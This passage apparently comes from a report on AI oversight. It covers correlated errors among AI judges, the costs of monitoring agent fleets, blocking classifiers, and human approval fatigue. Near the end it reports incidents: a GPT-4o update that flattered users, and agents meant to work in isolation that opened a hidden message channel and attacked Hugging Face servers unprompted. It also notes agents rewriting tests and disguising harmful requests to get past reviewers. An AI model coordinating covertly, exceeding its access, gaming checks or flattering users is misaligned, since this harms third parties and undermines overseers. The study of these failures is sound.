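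When two models both answered a HELM question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. A regression then estimated which factors are associated with higher agreement.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Two models of average accuracy from different companies | 39.8% | 60.2% |
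| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same basic architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

Models of similar size also agreed more. On HELM, accuracy mattered about six times as much for agreement as coming from the same company. That is unwelcome for oversight because a developer would want the strongest models as reviewers, but some of the agreement has an innocent explanation. Strong models can rule out implausible options, and if only one plausible wrong answer remains, any two that err must choose it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

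They also found that Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They know of no public link between the two. A developer who buys models from two companies may therefore be getting nearly the same model twice.

Kim and colleagues simulated the effect of such agreement on hiring by a group of firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got none. Some of them were presumably unqualified, but applicants rejected by one firm clearly had a much smaller chance at the others than they would have had if the firms ranked independently.

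When reviewers can only approve or reject, each piece of work has only one possible wrong verdict, so how often reviewers err on the same piece of work matters more than how often their wrong answers match.

### Judges and models that err alike

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, wanted a measure of similarity that accuracy alone can't inflate. Two models that are each right 90% of the time agree on most questions, whatever their mistakes look like. The measure, CAPA, corrects for chance with the same formula as Cohen's kappa, but defines observed and chance agreement differently. Observed agreement uses the probabilities that the models give to each option. For one question it is the sum, over all options, of the first model's probability times the second's, and the researchers average this over all questions. Chance agreement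 is what two unrelated models of the same quality would reach:

chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities the two models give to the correct option, and k is the number of options. If both models average 0.8 on ten-option questions, chance agreement is 0.644. If their observed agreement is 0.75, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.644) / (1 − 0.644), or 0.30.

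Nine judges then marked free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models that were more similar to it by CAPA, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accurate models also tend to be more similar to good judges, so Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. The correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one case, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on a multiple-choice version with known answers and the Llama model scored 51%.

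This fits the idea that judges repeat their own mistakes when they grade, which can happen without any bias toward a provider. Kim and colleagues saw the same pattern on HELM, where judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially related ones, and underrated stronger ones. For the developer, checking the provider's name is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how the two models' mistakes overlap.

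Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups.

They did find that differences between models were useful in training. They had small models label training data for larger ones, in 12 pairings and on 15 tasks. The large models began at 75.1% accuracy on average, and the small ones, which had specialised in the task, were 4.1 points better. After training on the small models' labels, the large models had improved by 7.4 points, which put them ahead of the small ones. The large models gained more when their mistakes had differed more from the small models' (the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy).

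### Do three forecasters really count as 1.2?

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports the most dramatic figure for how closely the errors of models from rival companies match. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the usual formula for the effective number of judges, three forecasters with that correlation count as 1.2 independent ones (Spiro writes 1.3). Spiro puts the correlation for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3 and concludes that the models work as "a single oracle with noise".

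The comparison looks unfair because everyone who forecasts an event shares its outcome, which alone makes their errors correlate. Two people who know nothing and always forecast 50% would both be 0.5 too low when an event happens and 0.5 too high when it doesn't. Their errors would have a correlation of 1 even if they had never heard of each other.

Independent knowledge reduces the effect without removing it. Suppose half of all events happen, and each forecaster gets a private clue that is right 80% of the time, so each says either 80% or 20%. When the event happens, a forecaster's average error is

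0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × (−0.8) = −0.32

and when it doesn't, the average error is +0.32. The clues are independent once the outcome is fixed, so the covariance of the two errors is 0.32², or about 0.102. Each error has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. The correlation is therefore 0.64, between two forecasters who have no blind spot in common.

The same algebra gives a general baseline. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the events they give 70% happen 70% of the time. For two equally good, calibrated forecasters whose forecasts are independent once the outcome is fixed:

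error correlation = B / V

B is the Brier score (the average squared error), and V is the variance of the outcomes, which can't exceed 0.25. The three models' Brier scores average about 0.175, so independent forecasters of that quality would show a correlation of at least 0.70. That accounts for most of the 0.77. The 0.70 baseline is rough because the models weren't calibrated. All three overestimated the chance of a yes, which is itself a shared bias.

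The human range of 0.1 to 0.3, which Spiro takes from earlier work on crowds, fails the same test. Two calibrated and independent forecasters would need a Brier score under 0.075 to get below 0.3, and even Metaculus's combined community forecast scored 0.084 on these questions. The range probably reflects a different kind of estimate. Human forecasters also aren't a good example of independence. *Combining Forecasts* (2020) says that forecasts are almost always positively correlated, often highly so. In *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025), the gains from averaging more professional economic forecasters diminished sharply.

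The figure of 1.2 is misleading for the same reason. In the example with private clues, the formula would count three forecasters as 1.3 independent ones. Yet a majority of the three would be right 89.6% of the time, the same as with three independent votes, compared with 80% for one forecaster. It would be fairer to calculate the correlation separately for events that happened and events that didn't, and to do the same for individual people on the same questions.

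### Judges in 2026

Studies of judges mostly avoid this problem because they score each verdict only as right or wrong. With this scoring, the correlation is close to 0 if two judges' mistakes are unrelated.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* tests GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges. The models had to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs from RewardBench, a general benchmark. A second test used 300 pairs from a safety dataset. The first three columns of figures below come from RewardBench.

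| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Counts as | Majority vote, RewardBench | Majority vote, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 judges | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 judges | 88.2% | 65.3% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 judges | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 judges | 91.5% | 71.3% |

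In this test, using judges from different providers did not make their errors more independent. The three judges from three companies had more similar errors than the three from Google. Across all six strong models, pairs from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models.

Some of the correlation may come from wrong labels in the benchmark. Suppose 3% of RewardBench's labels are wrong, and each strong judge otherwise errs independently on 5% of pairs. Strong judges would then be marked wrong on the same mislabelled pairs, so they would appear to be 92% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.33. The same 3% would produce a correlation of 0.07 between a strong judge and an open model that scores 66%, which matches what the researchers measured. When they flipped up to 10% of the labels at random, the correlation barely changed. But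 they did this with the small open models, which make so many real mistakes that a few false ones have little effect on the result.

Bad labels at that rate still wouldn't explain all of the 0.56, and pairs hard enough to fool every strong model would produce the same pattern. Someone could tell bad labels from hard pairs by rereading the pairs that all three judges failed, at most about 30.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested somewhat older models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Errors were only slightly more correlated between judges from the same family (about 0.44) than between judges from different families (0.39). The three most similar pairs were all models from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the most similar at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of votes from 2.18 to 1.93, and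 asking the judges to reason step by step also lowered it. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

In the same study, ten people counted as 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, which implies correlations of only 0.08 to 0.16. This comparison is biased in the people's favour because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 annotators had said. A mistake that most people make would count as correct, and any model that avoided it would be marked wrong.

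These tests all use short texts. The correlation may differ for code review, as *Nine Judges* acknowledges, and for monitors that watch an agent for hours. Ron and colleagues also found shared mistakes across systems in an experiment closer to agents' real work, but their agents wrote code and didn't review any.

### Why models converge

Shared training data is the usual suspected cause of shared mistakes, since every large developer starts from much the same public internet. Forecasting questions, for example, often stay open for a long time on public sites, so people's forecasts can end up in training data or search results. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a model can then copy the crowd. Three models that copied the same crowd would share its errors. Spiro found that the models were too optimistic about much the same topics as human forecasters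 had been before ChatGPT's launch (a correlation of 0.87). That correlation is based on only five topics, so it is weak evidence at most.

Later training can also give models from different providers the same mistakes. Developers often train one model on text written by another, as in the open recipes that Sharma and colleagues studied. If two companies did this with the same teacher model, both of their models would inherit its mistakes. A shared judge could have the same effect without any copied text. If a judge wrongly rewards confident reports, every model trained against it learns to write them, and a reviewer model from any of those companies may have learnt to favour them.

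The evidence is mixed on whether later training makes models' mistakes more alike. Goel and colleagues found the convergence stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which fits the idea that later training is partly responsible. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested the idea directly by training three small models further on preference data. Their error correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. But training lasted only 100 steps and used about 200 examples, so the result can't rule out an effect from the far longer training at large companies.

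The task itself can also cause shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson's students had no common training set in this sense, but they still made mistakes on the same geometry. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which earlier researchers had tested and they themselves had rewritten. Ron and colleagues found one ambiguity, about angles, that misled some agents, but the mistake about circles was simply bad geometry. Goel and colleagues found models only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty probably isn't the main reason better models make similar mistakes.

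How a developer should fix an error depends on its cause. A reviewer with different training data might avoid an error that came from the data. But even a person may misread an ambiguous specification, so in that case the developer should rewrite the specification.

### What a second provider is good for

The case for mixed panels is stronger than it looks from these numbers, because the realistic alternative is often more copies of the same model. Two copies of the Qwen judge, or two of the MiniMax judge, had error correlations of about 0.7 or more, so even two related but different models are an improvement. In 2024, Verga and colleagues proposed replacing a single large judge with a panel of smaller models from several families, and the panel did better across six datasets. In *Nine Judges*, the best single judge matched or beat that study's panel, but a developer may not know which judge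 is best, and a panel limits the damage from choosing badly.

Some failures also depend on the model. For example, the call for AI to dominate people spread among agents on some companies' models but not on others'. Anderson, who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, recommends that monitors always be different models from the agents they watch, ideally from a different family, because many agents may read the same web page or shared code. If something in it triggers a failure in one agent, it may do the same to all copies of that model, including one serving as the monitor. Anderson says that monitors are usually different models already, but not usually from different families.

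His advice is sensible, though the studies above support the first half more than the second. It also doesn't help against a bad incentive. In the review game, approval without checking soon re-emerged after a different model took over one of the two roles.

A rival company can contribute its own tests and testers as well as its model. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to go along with simulated misuse, and OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual errors. The two companies' test questions differed, as did the people who chose them. *Combining Forecasts* recommends this kind of variety to forecasters, who can get independent errors by using different data or methods. Nobody has measured how many problems such an exchange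 finds that the developer's own tests would have missed.

### Weaker but different, or stronger but similar

The RewardBench figures allow a rough calculation of what a second reviewer adds. Suppose the first reviewer errs on 8% of changes, whether they are sound or flawed, and either reviewer can block a change. The second could be another strong model, with the same error rate and a correlation of 0.56, or a small open model that errs 34% of the time with a correlation of 0.07. The chance that both err on the same change is

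p₁p₂ + r · √( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) )

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and r is the correlation.

| Second reviewer | Flawed changes that pass, per 1,000 | Sound changes blocked, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 80 |
| Strong but similar | 48 | 112 |
| Weak but different | 36 | 384 |

The weak reviewer catches more of what the first reviewer missed, but it also blocks more than a third of the good work. That rate of false alarms may be acceptable for a change to the login program, but it would be too high for every change a thousand agents make.

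Under a majority vote, whether to use only the strong models or a larger panel depends on how much better the strong models are. On RewardBench, the three strong judges were far more accurate than the open models, and they beat the panel of all eleven by seven pairs out of 400. On the safety dataset, their lead was small, and the larger panel won by ten pairs out of 300. Both margins are small enough to be due to chance. In Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation, firms found the best applicants by using the latest model from each company, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly selected models. So a developer should probably put accuracy first, then choose judges that make different mistakes from among those that are accurate enough.

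### Another company or another kind of check

An executable test can also be wrong, but for different reasons than a reviewer reading a report. Two reviewers from different companies may both believe attempt B's report, but trying to log in with a wrong password shows whether attempt B works, however convincing the report is.

Tests catch only the mistakes they cover. The programs with the circle mistake had all passed 200 random tests, but a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has only an 8% chance of failing any of them. A single test with three points almost in a line would have exposed the mistake, if the test's author had known the right answer. An agent that misunderstands the circle will write that misunderstanding into its own tests, so the tests should come from someone else, and the agent shouldn't be able to see or edit them.

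Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming that programs fail independently at the extremely low failure rates life-critical systems need. If two programs each fail once in a million cases, independence predicts a joint failure once in a trillion. Running a trillion tests at a thousand per second would take about 32 years.

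People differ from AI reviewers in another way, because they know what they wanted from the software. AI reviewers missed nearly all the valid concerns that people had raised about instruction files for coding agents, so human review found problems there that more AI reviews apparently did not. But models learn from human text and labels, and a confident report can mislead both people and models. None of these studies measures how much the errors of people and AI judges overlap when they review agents' work.

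A second provider may be most useful when the developer treats disagreement as an alarm instead of taking a vote. Knight and Leveson describe two early systems that worked this way. The Airbus A310 had two programs controlling its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their results differed too much. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red.

Ron and colleagues' data suggest that this would work fairly well for AI-written code. Of the 1,128 possible pairs of programs, 777 contain at least one program that failed during the million cases. In at least 656 of those pairs, or 84%, the two programs gave different results on some input, so comparing them would have revealed an error. The comparison would also have given an engineer a specific input to check against the specification, though it wouldn't have shown which program was right.

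The same approach makes a weak but different reviewer more useful. Letting the reviewer block 384 sound changes in 1,000 would be intolerable. Instead, it could propose a test for each objection. The developer's software can run the test on the old and new versions of the code, and call a person only if the results differ in a way the change was not meant to cause.

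## What each signal costs as the number of agents grows

Calling a person only when two test results differ saves money because people's time is by far the most expensive part of oversight. The gap was already wide in 2023, when Lee and colleagues estimated the price of one comparison between two summaries. Their prompts to the AI labeller averaged 830 tokens and its reasoning 61, and they asked twice to cancel the effect of order. At GPT-4's prices, that came to

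2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 = $0.057, or about $0.06

Google's labelling service charged about $0.11 per 50 words, so having a person read the same 304 words of text and summaries cost $0.67. The estimate leaves out annotator training, experts' higher pay and the work of setting up the AI labeller. *HRLAIF* (2024) found a wider gap. Having three people label one pair of answers cost ¥6.3, while GPT-3.5 labelled all nine answers to a prompt for ¥0.32.

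Since then, AI labels have become cheaper, while human labels have not. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so Lee's comparison would now cost less than two cents with a far better judge. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the cost of a human label in 2026 at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and the cost of an AI label at less than a cent.

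### Rates of pay for human judges

The price of human feedback depends heavily on who gives it. An average AI trainer earns $31 an hour, and simple tasks pay $12 to $25, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. Experts cost much more. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Looks to Replace the Drudgery of Junior Bankers’ Workload* (2025) reported that OpenAI paid former investment bankers $150 an hour that year. A year later, recruiters were offering lawyers $400 an hour and software engineers up to $120, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Pay for the same skill can also differ widely between platforms. For software and IT roles, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found a median of $110 an hour on one platform and $30 on another in December 2026.

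Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor, which supplies such experts to AI laboratories, gave its average rate as $86 an hour in January 2026. Later that year, Dagens PS reported $111, and Mercor's chief executive said demand was three to four times what the company could supply. Some of the rise in the rate may reflect a different mix of experts. Fable 5.2, meanwhile, costs a fifth less than the previous version.

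Paying a person doesn't guarantee a human judgement, either. A Mercor spokeswoman said the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique the AI, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. Mercor makes its workers install time-tracking software partly for this reason. A developer who pays $111 an hour for human feedback may therefore get AI feedback for some of it, at more than a hundred times the usual price of AI feedback.

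### One day of 10,000 agents

Suppose 10,000 agents each produce 20 transcripts a day, and each transcript is 50,000 tokens long, or about 37,500 words. If Fable 5.2 reads a transcript and writes a 500-token verdict, the review costs

50,000 × $8 / 1,000,000 + 500 × $40 / 1,000,000 = $0.42

That comes to $84,000 a day for all 200,000 transcripts. A person who reads 250 words a minute needs two and a half hours per transcript, which costs $125 at an assumed $50 an hour. Having people read all the transcripts would cost $25 million a day and take 62,500 people working eight hours each. For comparison, Mercor's entire network of doctors, lawyers, engineers and scientists has just over 100,000 people.

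The cost of human feedback varies a lot with the assumptions, but it stays far above the cost of AI feedback. Crowdworkers at $15 an hour would cost $7.5 million a day, and engineers at $120 an hour would cost $60 million. If people checked only the errors that an AI judge had flagged, and took half an hour per run as the *Counsel* annotators did for code, the developer would need 12,500 reviewers, who would cost $5 million a day at $50 an hour.

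Both costs grow in proportion to the population, at $8.40 per agent per day for the AI judge and $2,500 for people who read in full. The obvious compromise is to have the AI judge read everything and pass a share f of the transcripts to people:

daily cost = 200,000 × (cost of one AI review + f × $125)

The table gives this total for three judges. A developer guide by Noqta lists the smaller models' prices per million tokens as $3 and $15 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $1 and $5 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

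| Share passed to people | Reviewers needed | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $10,500 | $31,500 | $84,000 |
| 0.1% | 63 | $35,500 | $56,500 | $109,000 |
| 1% | 625 | $260,500 | $281,500 | $334,000 |
| 3% | 1,875 | $760,500 | $781,500 | $834,000 |
| 10% | 6,250 | $2,510,500 | $2,531,500 | $2,584,000 |

When people read only 1%, they still spend 5,000 hours a day and cost three times as much as having AI review everything, so a cheaper judge may not save money overall. Fable 5.2 costs $73,500 a day more than Haiku 4.5, but it makes up the difference if it lowers the share that people must read by 0.3 percentage points without missing more problems.

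Nobody has published a typical value of f for a population like this. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates teams of people and agents, using telemetry in which agents escalated between 1% and 3% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide to f because they measure escalations by agents, not alarms raised by judges.

The cost of AI review also depends on how soon the results are needed. Fable 5 costs half as much for work submitted in batches, according to ThePricer's *How Much Does Claude Fable 5 Cost?*. If Fable 5.2 gets the same discount, the daily cost of AI review would fall to $42,000. Batch processing suits training labels and next-day audits. Anthropic charges double for a fast mode, which would raise the daily cost to $168,000.

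### Checking each action before it runs

A reviewer working after the fact reads each transcript once. A monitor that can block actions has to judge each one as it comes, and to do so in context it must reread all the earlier steps. For a transcript of 100 equal steps, the monitor processes about 2.5 million tokens instead of 50,000. This costs $20 at the full input price, plus $2 for a hundred 500-token verdicts. At $22 per transcript, monitoring the whole population costs $4.4 million a day.

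Caching and one-word verdicts make this affordable, bringing the daily bill to about $180,000. With caching, the provider stores the computation for text that the model has already processed. Reusing it with Fable 5.2 costs $0.20 per million tokens, a fortieth of the normal input price, so the $20 falls to about $0.90. A one-word verdict costs almost nothing.

Published figures for the computation that monitoring adds to a model's own vary widely. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers that learn from a written list of what a chatbot may and may not help with. They increased computation by 23.7%, even though they were smaller than the model they guarded. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the next version added only about 1%. It uses a probe, a simple formula applied to internal states that the model already computes as it writes. The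 probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Both systems screen conversations about subjects like chemical weapons, so these figures may not apply to coding agents.

Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, tried a similar probe on agents' actions. The probe used about a hundred-millionth of the agent's computing, and a billionth of the computing used by a monitor that read the agent's written reasoning. By those figures, the monitor used about ten times as much computing as the agent.

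A probe needs access to the model's internal states, though, so a developer who rents a model from its provider can't build a probe for it, and a rival company's model can't be used instead. The probe in *The Agent Knew* also flagged between 7% and 14% of authorised critical actions, so a developer would need a second check.

### The cost of a written standard

Principles add a fixed cost for writing and testing the text. After that, each label costs the same as any other AI feedback. Suppose three engineers spend four weeks on a standard at $120 an hour. That is 480 hours, or $57,600. If a human label costs $5 and an AI label two cents, the standard pays for itself after about 11,600 labels. (Human feedback has fixed costs too, such as screening labellers and writing their instructions, which would lower that number.)

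Bai and colleagues used 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness. With prompts as short as Lee's, that many would cost about $3,300 from Fable 5.2, or $914,000 from people paid $5 per comparison. The difference matters most when the written principles change. A developer who adds a sentence about rewritten tests can relabel the whole set for another $3,300, but then has to test the new wording and retrain the model.

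Caching also keeps a long standard cheap. A 10,000-token constitution in the judge's prompt adds $16,000 a day to the cost of reviewing 200,000 transcripts at full price, but only about $400 a day when it is cached.

Rubrics for individual tasks lose much of this advantage, because the developer has to pay the fixed cost again for every new task. An expert who charges $90 an hour and spends half an hour on each rubric costs $45 per rubric. If all 200,000 transcripts involved different tasks, the rubrics would cost $9 million a day. Having a model write them, as Gunjal and colleagues did, would cut the cost to a few cents per rubric, but the developer would still need a good reference answer for each task.

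### What sampling and filtering leave unread

People can also read a random sample of transcripts. If 300 transcripts contain no failure, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all transcripts contain one. Reading them costs $37,500 whether there are 1,000 agents or 100,000, and no other form of human review has a cost that stays fixed as the number of agents grows.

A clean sample limits only the likely rate of bad transcripts, and 1% of 200,000 is 2,000 a day. With ten times as many agents, the same clean sample would be compatible with almost 20,000. If one transcript in 10,000 is bad, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including one. Sampling is much better at detecting a fault that all the agents share, because the first transcript someone opens on the day it appears will probably show it. But sampling only detects failures, and any failure outside the sample still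 goes ahead.

A first filter that uses little compute can cover every action that needs checking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for the company's coding agent, in which Sonnet 4.6 decides whether each risky action may run. The model first gives a one-word answer, with instructions to err towards blocking, and then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged.

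| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick answer alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| With the second look | 0.4% | 17% |

The second check can only clear what the first one flagged, so it removes false alarms but adds misses. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

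A second review by the same model is cheap because it reuses nearly all of the first prompt. At Fable 5.2's prices, reviewing a cached transcript again costs three cents instead of 42. A review by another company's model costs the full amount because that model must process the transcript from scratch. Developers therefore have a financial reason to use the same model again, even when a different model's review would be more informative.

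Filters also save money by skipping some actions entirely. Claude Code's auto mode lets an agent read files and edit those in its project without calling the classifier, because people can review the edits later. OpenAI has a similar system for its agent Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions. The AI reviewer never examines the 9,280 that stay inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work freely. On the login program, attempt B rewrites a test inside the project, so neither system would check it. Both systems are meant to stop destructive or unsafe actions, so a developer needs a separate review to judge the quality of the work.

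In OpenAI's example, the AI reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 actions and denies seven. The agent finds a safer route in four of those cases and asks the user in three. Passing only such cases to people saves most of their time, but people never learn about the dangerous actions the reviewer confidently approved. In tests, the reviewer approved 9.7% of invented cases of overreach. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that an agent hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look routine.

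### False alarms and waiting

Most alarms will be false if serious problems are rare. Suppose one transcript in 1,000 contains a serious problem, or 200 a day. A judge that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the other transcripts raises 2,178 alarms a day, of which 180 are real. People then read 12 transcripts for each real problem they find, at a cost of about $1,500. If the agents improve until only one transcript in 10,000 has a serious problem, people read 112 for each one they find, at a cost of $14,000.

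Both companies reduce this burden by sending denials to the agent instead of to a person. The agent learns why the reviewer blocked the action and tries another way, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. At Gusto, an Anthropic customer, about 10% of sessions included a denial. The same share in the example population would be 20,000 transcripts a day, far too many for people to check.

A retry also gives a badly behaved agent another chance to get past the reviewer. Claude Code therefore stops and asks the user after three denials in a row or 20 in a session, or ends the process if no user is there. Codex also stops after repeated denials.

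When agents do wait for people, the delay can be a bigger problem than the reading time. If each of the 200,000 transcripts contains 100 actions and 7.2% of actions need approval, people receive 1.44 million requests a day. At half a minute each, answering them takes 1,500 people. An agent that asks at midnight to make a harmless network request may also wait until morning for an answer. At OpenAI's ratio of three questions per 10,000 actions, people would receive 6,000 requests a day, or about 50 hours of work. Trębacz and colleagues caution that the ratio depends on the task and the sandbox's setup.

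### People who approve without reading

The figure of half a minute per request assumes that people read the requests. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate alone proves little about whether people read them. To test whether people would stop a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command.

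Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

Anthropic sells the product that won this comparison, and the testers had less at stake than real users because they weren't working on their own code. Those low stakes are less likely to explain the drop over a session, since the early and late testers had equally little to lose.

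These testers would also have added little as a second check. Auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of them, so using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode caught but only 5% of those it missed, which are the ones a second check needs to catch.

Some users stop being asked for approval at all. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule that automatically approved some commands, and most of those rules were broad enough to let almost any program run. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its staff allowed every command that begins with "python". An organisation may count these automatic approvals as human oversight because a person once clicked "allow".

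The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work. A plan is short, it comes before the user has seen fifty similar requests, and someone who knows what they want can tell whether it is wrong. A developer with limited time for human review probably gets more from having people review plans than from having them approve commands.

The developer can measure how carefully people read the transcripts that reach them by planting known faults, as Anthropic did. Suppose people review 2,000 flagged transcripts each day, and the developer adds 20 with faults that an engineer has already confirmed. Reading these 20 takes 50 hours and costs $2,500, which is 1% of the $250,000 a day already spent on human review. If reviewers find only three of the 20, most of that $250,000 pays for approvals from people who aren't checking closely enough to find faults.

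## What records from deployed agents show

Tests with planted faults measure how well reviewers catch mistakes that someone already knows about. For other mistakes, the main evidence comes from reports that AI companies publish after something has gone wrong. These reports cover real work by very large numbers of agents and users. But the company responsible usually decides what to release, and it has rarely changed only one thing at a time, so it is hard to tell which change caused the problem.

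### The update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI combines several reward signals when it trains a chat model, and gives each a weight. The April update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

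An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings come to 0.5 for the frank answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. If ratings have a share u of the total weight, the frank answer leads by

(0.8 − 0.5)(1 − u) + (0.5 − 0.9)u = 0.3 − 0.7u

The table shows how training under the RLHF penalty, with β = 0.1, would affect two answers that were equally likely at the start.

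| Weight of users' ratings | Frank answer's lead | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 5% |
| 20% | 0.16 | 17% |
| 40% | 0.02 | 45% |
| 50% | −0.05 | 62% |

At a weight of 20%, the frank answer still gets the higher score, but flattery is already more than three times as common.

OpenAI then tested the update on a small number of users, looking at measures such as their ratings, their choices between two answers and how much they used it. The users seemed to like it, and the update passed. But the test relied on much the same signal as the training. A model trained on users' approval will tend to do well on such a test, just as the models in the experiments by Sharma and Gunjal did well with the judge that had trained them.

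Some of the expert testers who talk to each new OpenAI model before release had said that the updated model's behaviour felt slightly off, though none of the testers specifically reported flattery. OpenAI had to choose between their impression and the users' approval. It released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

Human feedback on the update conflicted, with quick ratings from many users in favour and doubts from a few people who knew OpenAI's written standard well. That standard, the Model Spec, explicitly discourages flattery, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured flattery, so the written principle didn't stop the bad update.

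Users' reactions also helped OpenAI see the problem within two days of the release. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This may help, because someone who acted on bad encouragement will probably rate it differently a month later, but it would also make the signal slower. Because the update changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier chats, the record can't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

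### Agents that tried to satisfy a scorer

A much larger failure in July 2026 involved an automatic grade. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. Each of the benchmark's 898 tasks gives an agent a program with a known weakness. The agent has to use that weakness to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages on an internal service, and they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in five days. Two of the investigators were staff of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI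 investigating what the agents did.

About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. They ran code on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. About 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

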